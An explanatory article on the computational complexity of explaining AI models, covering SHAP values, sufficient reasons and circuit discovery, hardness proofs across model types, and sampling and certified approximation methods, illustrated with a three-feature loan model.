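# The computational difficulty of explaining AI models

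## Explanations as computational problems

An explanation of an AI model's output is an account of why the model returned that output. A model here is a trained function that takes input features, such as the entries on a loan application, and returns an output, such as approval or rejection. Researchers have stated several kinds of explanation as exact computational problems. They have then used computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, to find out how long a computer would need to produce such explanations.

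Explaining a neural network's output can be computationally hard even for someone who has all the network's weights and can run it on any input and record the activity of each neuron. An explanation usually compares the actual output with what the model would have returned on other inputs, or with some of its parts switched off, and the number of alternatives doubles with every added yes/no feature or neuron. Theorists have proved several standard kinds of explanation intractable for this reason, while other researchers have built approximate and certified methods and tried them on trained networks. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further and argues informally that some decisions of advanced AI have no explanation that is both accurate and comprehensible.

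A very small model can illustrate the problems. Suppose a bank's model reads three yes/no features of a loan applicant: A, a steady income; B, a guarantor; and C, property to pledge. It approves the loan if the applicant has A and at least one of B and C. One applicant has all three and gets the loan. Among all applicants, the features are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 (present) or 0 (absent), so the eight possible combinations are equally common. The model approves three of them, so its average output is 3/8.

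The applicant might want to know how much each feature contributed to the approval, or which features were enough to determine it. An engineer at the bank might want to know which neurons produced it. These questions have different answers, even for a model this simple.

### How much each feature contributed

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP values, which adapt the Shapley value, Lloyd Shapley's rule in cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. People use SHAP values to see how much each feature raised or lowered a particular prediction when the model is too complicated to read.

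The calculation starts with none of the applicant's features known, when the best estimate of the output is the average, 3/8. It then reveals the features one at a time, each time averaging the output over all applicants who match the features revealed so far. The change in this average when a feature is revealed is that feature's contribution in that order. The feature's SHAP value is the mean of its contributions over every possible order.

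| Order of revealing | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B, A, C | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| C, B, A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Mean (SHAP value) | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

In the top row, revealing A raises the estimate from 3/8 to 3/4, since three in four applicants with A also have B or C. Revealing B then makes approval certain, so revealing C adds nothing.

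A feature's contribution depends only on which features came before it, whatever their order, so the usual formula groups the orders by subset:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $v(S)$ is the average output over inputs that agree with the applicant on the features in $S$. For A, the subsets are the empty set, {B}, {C} and {B,C}, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3:

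$$\phi_A = \tfrac13\left(\tfrac34-\tfrac38\right) + \tfrac16\left(1-\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac16\left(1-\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac13\left(1-\tfrac12\right) = \tfrac{11}{24}$$

For B, the subsets are the empty set, {A}, {C} and {A,C}:

$$\phi_B = \tfrac13\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac38\right) + \tfrac16\left(1-\tfrac34\right) + \tfrac16\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac13\left(1-1\right) = \tfrac{1}{12}$$

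C has the same value as B by symmetry. The three values add up to 5/8, which is the output, 1, minus the average output, 3/8. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) notes that the same sum rule holds for every model. This rule matters a good deal for the complexity of the problem.

Lundberg and Lee justify averaging over orders with a uniqueness theorem. They consider methods that give each feature one number and explain the prediction as a baseline plus the sum of those numbers. They require that this total match the model's output, that a missing feature get zero, and that a feature's number never fall when the model changes in a way that leaves the feature's contribution at least as large as before. Given a choice of how to represent a missing feature, only the Shapley formula meets all of these conditions.

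### Which features settle the output

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a set of an input's features that, held fixed, guarantees the same output whatever the other features are. This definition doesn't involve averages. In the paper's example, a journal's automated system rejects a submission for running over ten pages in a font smaller than 11 points. The system would reject any submission with that length and font size, whatever its other features.

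For the loan applicant, {A,B} is a sufficient reason because the model approves anyone with A and B, whether or not they have C. Likewise, {A,C} is a sufficient reason. {A} is not, because the model rejects an applicant who has only a steady income, and neither is {B,C}, because approval requires A. The full set {A,B,C} is also a sufficient reason, but a useless one, because all of an input's features together always determine the model's output. The interesting task is to find a smallest sufficient reason, meaning one with the fewest features. Here, {A,B} and {A,C} are both smallest, with two features each.

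C has the same SHAP value as B, but the sufficient reason {A,B} leaves C out. These results are consistent because SHAP splits credit between B and C as alternatives, while a sufficient reason needs only one of them.

SHAP values also depend on how features are distributed among applicants, while sufficient reasons do not. If every applicant to this bank had a steady income, A's SHAP value would drop to 0 and B and C would get 1/8 each, even though the approval rule had not changed. The smallest sufficient reasons would still be {A,B} and {A,C}, because the guarantee covers every combination of features, including those that no real applicant has.

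### Which neurons produce the output

Both of those explanations treat the model as a function from features to outputs. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) instead studies circuits inside the network. A sufficient circuit is a subset of the network's neurons that still reproduces a given behaviour when the other neurons are removed. The behaviour can be local (the outputs on a few known inputs) or global (the outputs on all possible inputs).

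Suppose a network implements the loan rule with three hidden neurons. Neuron 1 is active when the applicant has A and B, neuron 2 when the applicant has A and C, and neuron 3 when the applicant has all three. The output neuron approves the loan if any of them is active. For the applicant with all three features, every hidden neuron is active, so any one of them plus the output neuron is a sufficient circuit. Reproducing the decision for all eight kinds of applicant requires neurons 1 and 2, but not neuron 3. Without neuron 1, for example, the network would wrongly reject someone with A and B but not C.

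The complete network is nevertheless a quasi-minimal circuit as Adolfi and colleagues define it, because it is sufficient and at least one of its neurons, such as neuron 1, is known to be indispensable. Other neurons may be superfluous. If a bank built the same rule from different neurons, the SHAP values and sufficient reasons would stay the same, but the circuits would differ.

Deleting neurons one at a time until no further deletion is possible does not always find the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example. Its circuit takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and has six components whose outputs feed into an exclusive-or, which returns 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Component $v_1$ copies $x_2$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ each copy $x_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ each compute the exclusive-or of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $v_6$ is always 0. The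 duplicates cancel, so the circuit returns $x_2$.

The set $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ also returns $x_2$, and deleting any single component breaks it. But deleting $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which returns $x_2$ on its own. Pruning can't lead from $\{v_2, v_4\}$ to $v_1$ at all, because $\{v_2, v_4\}$ works and no smaller part of it does. Hadad and colleagues therefore distinguish four grades of minimality: a circuit may have one indispensable component, break when any single component is removed, break when any group of components is removed, or have the fewest components of all.

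### Why trying every subset fails

A person can check all eight subsets of three features by hand. A model with 100 yes/no features has $2^{100}$ subsets, or about $10^{30}$, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. A network with 100 neurons has the same number of candidate circuits. SHAP requires even more computation, because each subset requires an average over inputs, and for the empty subset that average covers all $2^{100}$ possible applicants. In the paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee called exact computation "challenging" and proposed approximations.

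But a problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. A hundred names can be ordered in about $10^{158}$ ways, yet a computer can alphabetize them with fewer than a thousand comparisons. Arguing that no such shortcut exists for explanations requires a way to compare problems, which complexity theory provides.

### The complexity classes

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. For $n = 100$, $n^3$ is only a million. A polynomial-time algorithm can answer the question "What does the model decide about this applicant?" by running the network once.

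A reduction solves one problem using a subroutine for another, without spending too much time on the translation (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026, *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*). For example, suppose we have a subroutine for SHAP values and want to know how many of the eight kinds of applicant the model approves. We add up the three SHAP values to get 5/8, subtract that from the output, 1, to get the average output, 3/8, and multiply by eight to get three. Counting approved applicants therefore reduces to computing SHAP values, so computing SHAP values must be at least as hard as counting.

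NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One such problem is whether changing at most a given number of features would reverse a decision. For the loan applicant and a limit of one, the answer is yes, because the model rejects the application when A is taken away. Finding such a change may require a long search, but checking a proposed one takes only a single run of the model.

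In coNP, unlike NP, the "no" answers are the ones with easily checked proofs. "Is {A,B} a sufficient reason?" is a coNP question because a single applicant who has A and B but is rejected by the model proves a "no". Proving a "yes" means ruling out every such counterexample. The loan model has only two cases to check, C present and C absent. With 100 features and two of them fixed, there would be $2^{98}$ cases.

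The class Σ2p (read "sigma-two-p") includes problems that nest a search for counterexamples inside a search for a solution. A typical one is "Does this approval have a sufficient reason with at most two features?", which asks whether some set of one or two features, or even none, has no counterexample. Someone may propose {A,B}, but checking the proposal is itself a coNP question, so even a correct guess can be hard to confirm. Most researchers believe that the hardest problems in Σ2p are harder than anything in NP.

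#P (read "sharp-P") contains counting problems, such as the number of applicants the model approves. One approved applicant proves that approval is possible but says little about whether the count is three or three billion. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) a theorem of Toda's by which a whole hierarchy of classes, NP, coNP and Σ2p among them, reduces to #P. A fast method for counting would thus give fast methods for all the other questions above.

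A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Theorists usually prove that a problem is hard by reducing a known hard problem to it. P is the class of yes/no problems that have polynomial-time algorithms. A problem counts as intractable if it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless a standard conjecture, such as P ≠ NP, is false.

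### Worst cases and unproved conjectures

Every question about the loan model is easy, which is consistent with the hardness theorems. Hardness is a worst-case property of a whole problem, including all the models and inputs it allows. It means that no polynomial-time algorithm gets every instance right, but many instances may still be quick to solve. Adding 97 features that have no effect on the loan decision leaves the SHAP values of A, B and C unchanged, and the new features get 0. Anyone who can read the rule still needs to consider only eight subsets. For an arbitrary network, however, showing that a feature has no effect requires ruling out every counterexample.

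Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that little is yet known about which instances interpretability researchers will face, so it makes sense to ask first what can be solved without extra assumptions. They also suggest that experimental results support the worst-case picture as a lower bound on real difficulty. That suggestion is empirical and does not follow from the theorems, because a proof that some networks are hard to explain does not show whether training tends to produce them.

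The proofs are also conditional. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but Fortnow still described the question as open on 3 December 2026 in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), and MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* lists it as unsolved. If P equaled NP, every problem in NP, coNP and Σ2p would have a polynomial-time algorithm, but the counting problems in #P might still not have one.

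The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture related to P ≠ NP, held that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying many conditions that each involve three yes/no variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential, and which also counts the solutions. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis as well. Neither result gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so neither refutes P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutations, then raising it to 96% when both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue.

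The refutations have had little practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that even the faster version of its algorithm is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow similarly argues that P and NP could be equal by way of an algorithm too slow to use, or different while existing solvers still work well on the instances people care about.

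## Proofs that exact explanations are intractable

### SHAP values and the average output

When a model's features are independent, computing its SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing its average output. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved this for every model that runs quickly on a single input, by reducing each problem to the other in polynomial time. The sum rule gives one of these reductions, as in the loan example.

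The other direction is harder because the SHAP formula has exponentially many terms, while an average is a single number. The proof relies on the formula giving all subsets of the same size the same weight. To find A's SHAP value when there are $n$ other features, we first fix A at 1 and call the resulting function of the other features $G$. For each size $k$, let $v_k$ be the sum, over all sets of $k$ other features, of the average of $G$ once those features are revealed. The formula uses only the $n+1$ totals $v_0, \dots, v_n$ and the same totals with A fixed at 0.

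We can get these totals by changing the probabilities. Choose a number $z > 0$, and replace each feature's probability $p$ of having the applicant's value with $(p+z)/(1+z)$. If $E_z[G]$ is the average of $G$ under the shifted probabilities, then

$$v_0 + z\,v_1 + z^2 v_2 + \dots + z^n v_n = (1+z)^n\, E_z[G].$$

This is because we can produce exactly the shifted probabilities by tossing a biased coin for each feature. With probability $z/(1+z)$ we fix the feature at the applicant's value, and otherwise we draw it as before. The probability that we fix one particular set of $k$ features and no others is $z^k/(1+z)^n$, so $E_z[G]$ is the sum of the totals $v_k$, each weighted by that probability.

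In the loan model with A fixed at 1, $G$ is "B or C". Its average is 3/4 with nothing revealed, 1 with B revealed, 1 with C revealed, and 1 with both revealed, so the totals for zero, one and two revealed features are 3/4, 2 and 1. At $z = 1$ the left side is $3/4 + 2 + 1 = 3.75$. On the right, the shifted probability is 3/4, so "B or C" holds with probability 15/16, and the right side is $4 \times 15/16 = 3.75$.

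Someone who didn't know the totals could compute the right side at $z = 1$, 2 and 3, which gives 3.75, 8.75 and 15.75, and solve three linear equations for the three unknowns. With A fixed at 0 the model rejects everyone, so those totals are all 0. Half of all applicants have A anyway, so revealing it closes only half the gap between the two cases, and

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac34 + \tfrac16\cdot 2 + \tfrac13\cdot 1\right) = \tfrac{11}{24},$$

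as before. In general, $n+1$ different values of $z$ give $n+1$ equations with exactly one solution, and solving them takes on the order of $n^3$ steps.

Whether SHAP values are easy to compute for a kind of model therefore depends on whether its average output is. For linear regression, the average output is the output at the average input. In a decision tree, every input follows one path, so the average is the sum of the leaf values, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that leaf. For a tree ensemble that adds up its trees' outputs, the average is the sum of the trees' averages. SHAP values for all three kinds of model take polynomial time to compute.

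Exact SHAP values are #P-hard to compute for logistic regression, even though it differs from linear regression only in a final S-shaped function that turns the weighted sum into a probability. The proof uses a logistic regression model to encode the problem of counting the ways to choose numbers from a list that add up to half its total. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, which adds up to 10, each number has a yes/no feature for whether it is chosen. With suitable weights, the model's output is almost 1 if the chosen numbers add up to more than 5 and almost 0 otherwise.

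Each of the 16 subsets can be paired with its complement. Exactly one subset in each pair sums to more than 5, unless both sum to exactly 5. Only {1,4} and {2,3} sum to exactly 5, so seven of the 16 subsets exceed it and the average output is almost exactly 7/16. An algorithm that returned this average could therefore be used to count the subsets that sum to exactly 5, since $16 - 2 \times 7 = 2$. For long lists of large numbers, this counting problem is #P-hard. Networks with sigmoid neurons are at least as hard to explain, since each of their neurons is a logistic regression.

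### Features that depend on one another

Features are rarely independent in real data. For example, guarantors might be more common among applicants with a steady income. Learning that an applicant has a guarantor would then change the estimate of whether they have a steady income, so the guarantor feature could get a nonzero SHAP value even if the model didn't use it.

Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing SHAP values is hard even when the features depend on each other in a very simple way. In a naive Bayes distribution, one feature influences all the others, which are otherwise independent of each other. Deciding whether that feature's SHAP value exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard even for a function that just returns the feature, so simplifying the model does not avoid the difficulty. The feature's probability, given the revealed features, is a logistic function of them,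 which lets the proof again reduce from the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums.

Many programs use the data set itself as the distribution, treating each row as equally likely. Under this empirical distribution, finding a model's average output over a thousand rows takes a thousand runs, however many features there are. Yet computing SHAP values is still #P-hard, again for functions that return a single feature. The two problems are therefore no longer equivalent when features are dependent. Each of the exponentially many sets of revealed features can match a different group of rows, and the average over all rows gives little information about those groups.

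This result means that no repair could make TreeSHAP both exact and fast. Lundberg and colleagues designed this widely used algorithm to compute exact SHAP values for tree models in polynomial time, but that problem is #P-hard. Users had already pointed out online that TreeSHAP didn't compute the values as defined. Van den Broeck and colleagues give an example with two features and six rows: (0,0) and (1,1) occur twice each, and (0,1) and (1,0) once each. The tree splits on the first feature and then on the second. Of the three rows where the second feature is 0, two have 0 for the first feature, so the correct average gives the two possible outputs weights of 2/3 and 1/3. TreeSHAP gives them 1/2 each because it weights the branches by all six rows.

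But the weights of 1/2 are correct under another definition of SHAP. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare three variants:

- Conditional SHAP, the variant discussed so far, averages over inputs that match the revealed features.
- Interventional SHAP fills in the unknown features with values drawn from the data without regard to the revealed ones. In the six-row example, the first feature is 0 in half of the rows, which gives the weights of 1/2.
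- Baseline SHAP fills them in from one reference input. If we compare our loan applicant with someone who has none of the three features, A gets 2/3 and B and C get 1/6 each, instead of 11/24 and 1/12.

For decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles that add up their outputs, interventional and baseline SHAP can be computed in polynomial time. This holds even when the features follow a hidden Markov model, a family of distributions that includes independent and empirical distributions. Conditional SHAP is hard for the same models under the empirical distribution. Marzouk and colleagues also observe that TreeSHAP, which is fast, typically computes the interventional variant rather than the conditional one. It may therefore run the model on combinations of feature values that never occur together.

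None of the three variants is tractable for neural networks in general. Tree ensembles that take a majority vote are hard as well. The proof for baseline SHAP starts with a 3-SAT problem that has $m$ conditions and adds one extra feature. Each condition gets a tree that votes yes if the condition holds and the extra feature is 1, and another $m-1$ trees always vote no. The ensemble therefore returns yes only if all $m$ conditions hold and the extra feature is 1. The input is all 1s and the reference input is all 0s, so each set of revealed features corresponds to one way of setting the variables. Revealing the extra feature never changes a yes to a no, and it changes a no to a yes exactly when the variables satisfy every condition. Its SHAP value is therefore positive exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

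In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) found that ensembles of just two linear models are intractable to explain, while ensembles of a few decision trees are not.

### Smallest sufficient reasons

The difficulty with sufficient reasons is ruling out every counterexample. Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard this is for three kinds of model with yes/no features. The first is a decision diagram, which is like a decision tree except that branches can merge, and which tests no feature twice on any path. The second is a perceptron, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The third is a neural network with ReLU neurons, each of which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise.

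| Problem | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a given sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ2p-complete |
| Find the smallest change that reverses the output | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Count the approved inputs, with some features fixed | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

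The results for networks use the fact that a network can simulate any Boolean circuit, which is a combination of AND, OR and NOT gates. A ReLU neuron that computes $1 - x$ acts as a NOT gate. One that adds up $n$ inputs and subtracts $n-1$ acts as an AND gate, because the result is positive only if every input is 1. Combining these two gives an OR gate. Translating a circuit into a network takes polynomial time, so a fast way to answer a question about all networks would also answer it for all circuits.

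If a circuit returns 0 when all its inputs are 0, the empty set is a sufficient reason for that output only if the circuit returns 0 on every possible input. Checking a sufficient reason is therefore at least as hard as proving that a circuit can never return 1, which is a coNP-complete problem. Finding a smallest reason also requires a search over sets of features. A perfect solver for NP problems could check any one candidate immediately, but there would still be exponentially many candidates to consider. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding a smallest reason is Σ2p-complete by a reduction from a known problem about shortening a condition that guarantees a formula is true.

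Perceptrons are much easier to explain because their features don't interact. The loan rule is a perceptron that approves if $2A + B + C \ge 3$. We can find a smallest reason for our applicant's approval by adding features from the largest weight down until the total reaches the threshold even with everything else absent. A alone gives 2, and A with B gives 3, so {A,B} is a smallest sufficient reason.

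Decision trees are an intermediate case. One can check a proposed reason by following every branch that agrees with the fixed features and seeing whether all the leaves give the same output. But finding a smallest reason is NP-complete. The proof starts from the problem of finding the fewest points in a network of arrows without cycles such that every other point has an arrow from one of them. Barceló and colleagues turn each point into a feature and build a tree whose sufficient reasons are exactly the sets of points that have arrows to all the others.

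Which models are easier to explain therefore depends on the question. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is easier for perceptrons than for decision trees, but counting approved inputs is harder. Two counting problems can also differ in difficulty even when both are #P-complete. Counting for perceptrons is hard only when the weights have many digits, and a polynomial-time algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the right count. Under standard assumptions, neither is true of networks.

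Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another if questions about it fall in a lower complexity class. They test whether this measure agrees with the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. It mostly does, though the result depends on which questions one includes. They do not claim that this is the right notion of interpretability, since most definitions refer to human understanding, which is subjective.

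Small changes to the definition also move the boundary:

- If we ask only for a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped, rather than one with the fewest features, decision trees become easy. Adding features to a sufficient reason never spoils it, so dropping features one at a time works.
- Many researchers find an absolute guarantee too strict and ask only that the output stay the same with, say, 95% probability. But revealing another feature can lower that probability, and Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, note that even a reason with no droppable feature is then NP-hard to find for decision trees. They prove that the problem becomes polynomial again if the probability is averaged over all inputs instead of applying to one.
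- A sufficient reason must hold even for unrealistic inputs. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, study explanations that ignore such inputs, using a second model to detect them. If that detector is a neural network, explaining a simple decision tree can become NP-hard, because explaining the tree now involves reasoning about the detector.
- For additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, found that smallest sufficient reasons take polynomial time if each feature has a fixed, small set of possible values, but can be intractable for wider ranges of values if the separate functions are neural networks or boosted trees.

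Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small sufficient reason is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

### Circuits inside the network

The same work by Adolfi and colleagues applies this kind of analysis to neurons. Its central problem is to find a sufficient circuit with at most a given number of neurons. For one known input, the problem is NP-complete, and checking a proposed circuit only takes running it once and comparing its output with the network's. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, checking it means showing that no input makes them differ, and the problem becomes Σ2p-complete, the same jump as for sufficient reasons. A circuit that passes every test on a data set can still fail on other inputs, and confirming that it never fails is itself a hard problem.

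Adolfi and colleagues show that, if FPT ≠ W[1] (a standard conjecture of parameterized complexity), no algorithm can solve the problem in time that grows exponentially with the network's depth but only polynomially with everything else. Such an algorithm would have been good enough for shallow networks. The same is true for the number of input and output neurons, the largest weight and the size of the circuit requested, even if all of these are small at once.

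Approximation doesn't help much either. Under standard assumptions, the paper rules out five kinds of approximation for the smallest sufficient circuit. A polynomial-time algorithm cannot always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, or within whatever percentage of it we choose. It also cannot be correct on all but a few instances, correct with high probability, or always correct and usually fast. These results don't rule out an algorithm that guarantees a circuit at most, say, ten times larger than necessary.

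Circuits can be tested by setting neurons' activity to zero, but some researchers object that zero is an arbitrary value. A common alternative, activation patching, replaces neurons' activity with values recorded on another input. Finding a small set of neurons that controls the output when patched is also NP-complete for a given set of inputs, and is hard to approximate in the same five ways. All these proofs concern plain multilayer networks. Transformers contain such networks, so the results are also relevant to neuron-by-neuron searches in language models.

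Quasi-minimal circuits are much easier to find. For a known input, one can start with the whole network and remove neurons one at a time. The full network gives the right output and an empty one does not, so some removal must make the output wrong. The circuit just before that removal is sufficient, and the removed neuron is indispensable to it. In the loan network from the previous section, for the applicant with all three features, removing hidden neurons 1 and 2 does not change the decision, but then removing neuron 3 reverses it. Neuron 3 and the output neuron therefore form a quasi-minimal circuit.

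This takes at most one run per neuron, but it guarantees only that at least one neuron in the circuit is indispensable. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find quasi-minimal circuits that must work on all inputs. They also leave open, even for a single input, the problem of finding a circuit of any size in which every neuron is needed.

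## Approximate and certified explanations in practice

### Estimating SHAP values by sampling

The hardness theorems for SHAP values concern exact answers, but many users would be content with two correct decimal places. Random sampling can provide that accuracy if a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and its features are independent.

To take one sample of A's contribution, we draw a random order of the features and a random applicant. We give the random applicant the real applicant's values for every feature that comes before A in the order, and run the model. Then we do the same for A and run the model again. The sample is the change in the output. Suppose the order is B, A, C and the random applicant has none of the three features. The loan model still rejects the applicant after we add B but approves after we also add A, so this sample is 1. The mean over all possible samples is A's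 SHAP value, 11/24.

Every sample lies between −1 and 1, a range of width 2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent samples strays from its expected value, gives for $m$ samples

$$P\bigl(|\text{average} - \phi_A| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2m\varepsilon^2}{2^2}\right) = 2\exp\left(-\frac{m\varepsilon^2}{2}\right).$$

If we want the chance of a larger error to be at most $\delta$, we set the right side equal to $\delta$ and solve for $m$:

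$$m = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, this is $20{,}000 \times \ln 40$, or about 74,000 samples. The formula does not depend on the number of features.

Estimating all $n$ features accurately at once takes slightly more samples. The chance that at least one estimate misses its error bound is at most the sum of the separate chances, so replacing $\delta$ by $\delta/n$ is enough. Adding the real applicant's values one after another gives a sample for every feature, so one random order serves them all. With 100 features, this takes about 166,000 orders and 17 million runs of the model, compared with $2^{100}$ subsets. Greater precision adds far more work, since reducing the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many samples.

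The same bound holds for interventional SHAP even when features depend on one another, because that variant ignores any dependence between revealed and unknown features.

### Small values and close rankings

In *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2023) proved that a different kind of approximation, computing SHAP values to within a chosen percentage of the true value, is intractable for models that approve whenever at least one condition on a list holds. Under standard assumptions, no randomized algorithm can achieve every chosen percentage in time polynomial in the model's size and the precision demanded, even if each condition only requires one or two features to be present. The loan rule, "A and B" or "A and C", has this form. Such an algorithm does exist for counting the inputs these models approve, so for them SHAP values are harder to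 approximate than the count.

This is consistent with the sampling bound because a SHAP value can be extremely small. Suppose a model approves only applicants who have all 30 features, and we explain its rejection of someone who has none. Each feature's SHAP value is $-1/(30 \times 2^{30})$. A sample differs from 0 only if the feature comes first in the order and the random applicant has all 30 features, which happens about once in 32 billion samples. After 74,000 samples, the estimate will almost certainly be 0, which is well within 0.01 of the true value but has a relative error of 100%.

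In this example the features are interchangeable, so a formula gives the exact value anyway. For less regular rules, even telling whether a value is zero can be hard. For example, a rule might consist of a list of conditions, some of which may require a feature to be absent, plus one extra feature that guarantees approval by itself. For an applicant who has the extra feature, its SHAP value is zero exactly when the original list already approves everyone, and checking that is coNP-complete. Any percentage of zero is zero, so a relative approximation would have to return exactly 0 in that case and a nonzero value otherwise. This argument fails if no condition may require a feature to be absent. For that case, Arenas and colleagues base their proof on the known difficulty of approximating the largest group of mutually connected points in a network.

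An error of 0.01 hardly matters to someone explaining a loan decision, but ranking the features correctly is a more practical concern. Arenas and colleagues also show that no polynomial-time algorithm can always decide which of two features has the smaller SHAP value, even when conditions only require features to be present. In the loan model, sampling easily separates A from B, whose values are about 0.46 and 0.08. But if each estimate can be off by up to 0.01, sampling may put two features in the wrong order when their values differ by less than 0.02.

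### Guaranteed bounds on SHAP values

A SHAP value estimated by sampling is only probably close to the true value. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes lower and upper bounds that are certain to contain a neural network's SHAP value, and can tighten them until they meet. The algorithm puts subsets of features into groups and bounds a feature's contribution for a whole group at once. It gets these bounds from neural network verification programs, which prove that a network behaves in some way on every input in a region. Such a program can pass a range of inputs through the network layer by layer, tracking the range of values each neuron could take. If the resulting bounds are too loose, the algorithm splits the group into the subsets that contain a particular feature and those that don't.

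In the loan model, A contributes 3/8 when nothing else is known and 1/2 in the other three cases. With all four subsets in one group and perfect bounds, A's SHAP value must lie between 3/8 and 1/2. We then split the group on B. A contributes 1/2 in both subsets that contain B, which settles half of the total weight and raises the lower bound to 7/16. Splitting the other half on C gives exactly 11/24. The algorithm doesn't have to examine the two subsets in the settled group separately, and in a larger model such a group may contain billions of subsets.

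Boetius and colleagues tested the algorithm on small networks trained on tabular data, with ten inputs per data set and a ten-minute limit on one graphics processor. The table gives median run times for some of these tests. The percentages are half the distance between the bounds, relative to the network's output, and a dash means the algorithm did not reach that percentage within the time limit.

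| Data set | Features | Hidden neurons | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 8 | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Automobile | 25 | 64 | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 64 | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | 64 | 269 s | – | – |
| Lung cancer | 56 | 8 | – | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 64 | 13 s | – | – |

A standard program that tries every subset was faster on German credit, taking 9 seconds, but ran out of memory on everything larger. The new algorithm's run time depends on more than the number of features. It produced no useful result for the lung cancer network, which has only eight hidden neurons, yet it found exact values for an image classifier in 34 seconds after the researchers divided the image into 64 patches. For that classifier, it could prove that the output stayed constant across large groups of the $2^{64}$ subsets. Network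 size is not decisive either. In a test with 22 features, run time grew only linearly with the number of parameters, up to a hidden layer of 32,768 neurons. Boetius and colleagues suggest that the deciding factor is the complexity of the network's decision boundary.

Sampling is still usually the best choice for everyday use. If the breast cancer network's outputs lay between 0 and 1, estimating all 30 SHAP values to within 0.01 with 95% confidence would take about 4.4 million runs, or roughly nine billion multiplications, which is a small job for the same processor. Certified values are more useful for checking the faster estimators. Comparison with them showed that one recent estimator, TreeMSR, was accurate for some of the neural networks and poor for others, which its tests on tree models had not shown.

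### Sufficient reasons for a restricted model

Sampling is much less suited to sufficient reasons, since one missed counterexample makes the guarantee false. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the type of model to neural additive models, which pass each feature through its own small network and add up the results. It also weakens the guarantee, which holds only while the features outside the reason stay within a small range around their actual values.

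Their algorithm resembles the one for perceptrons. For each feature, a verifier computes how far a change could push the total towards the opposite decision. The algorithm sorts the features by this amount, then uses binary search to find how many of the most influential ones must be held fixed to guarantee the output. Because the features do not interact, no smaller set would guarantee the output. Each query to the verifier can still be hard in the worst case, but most involve a network with a single input.

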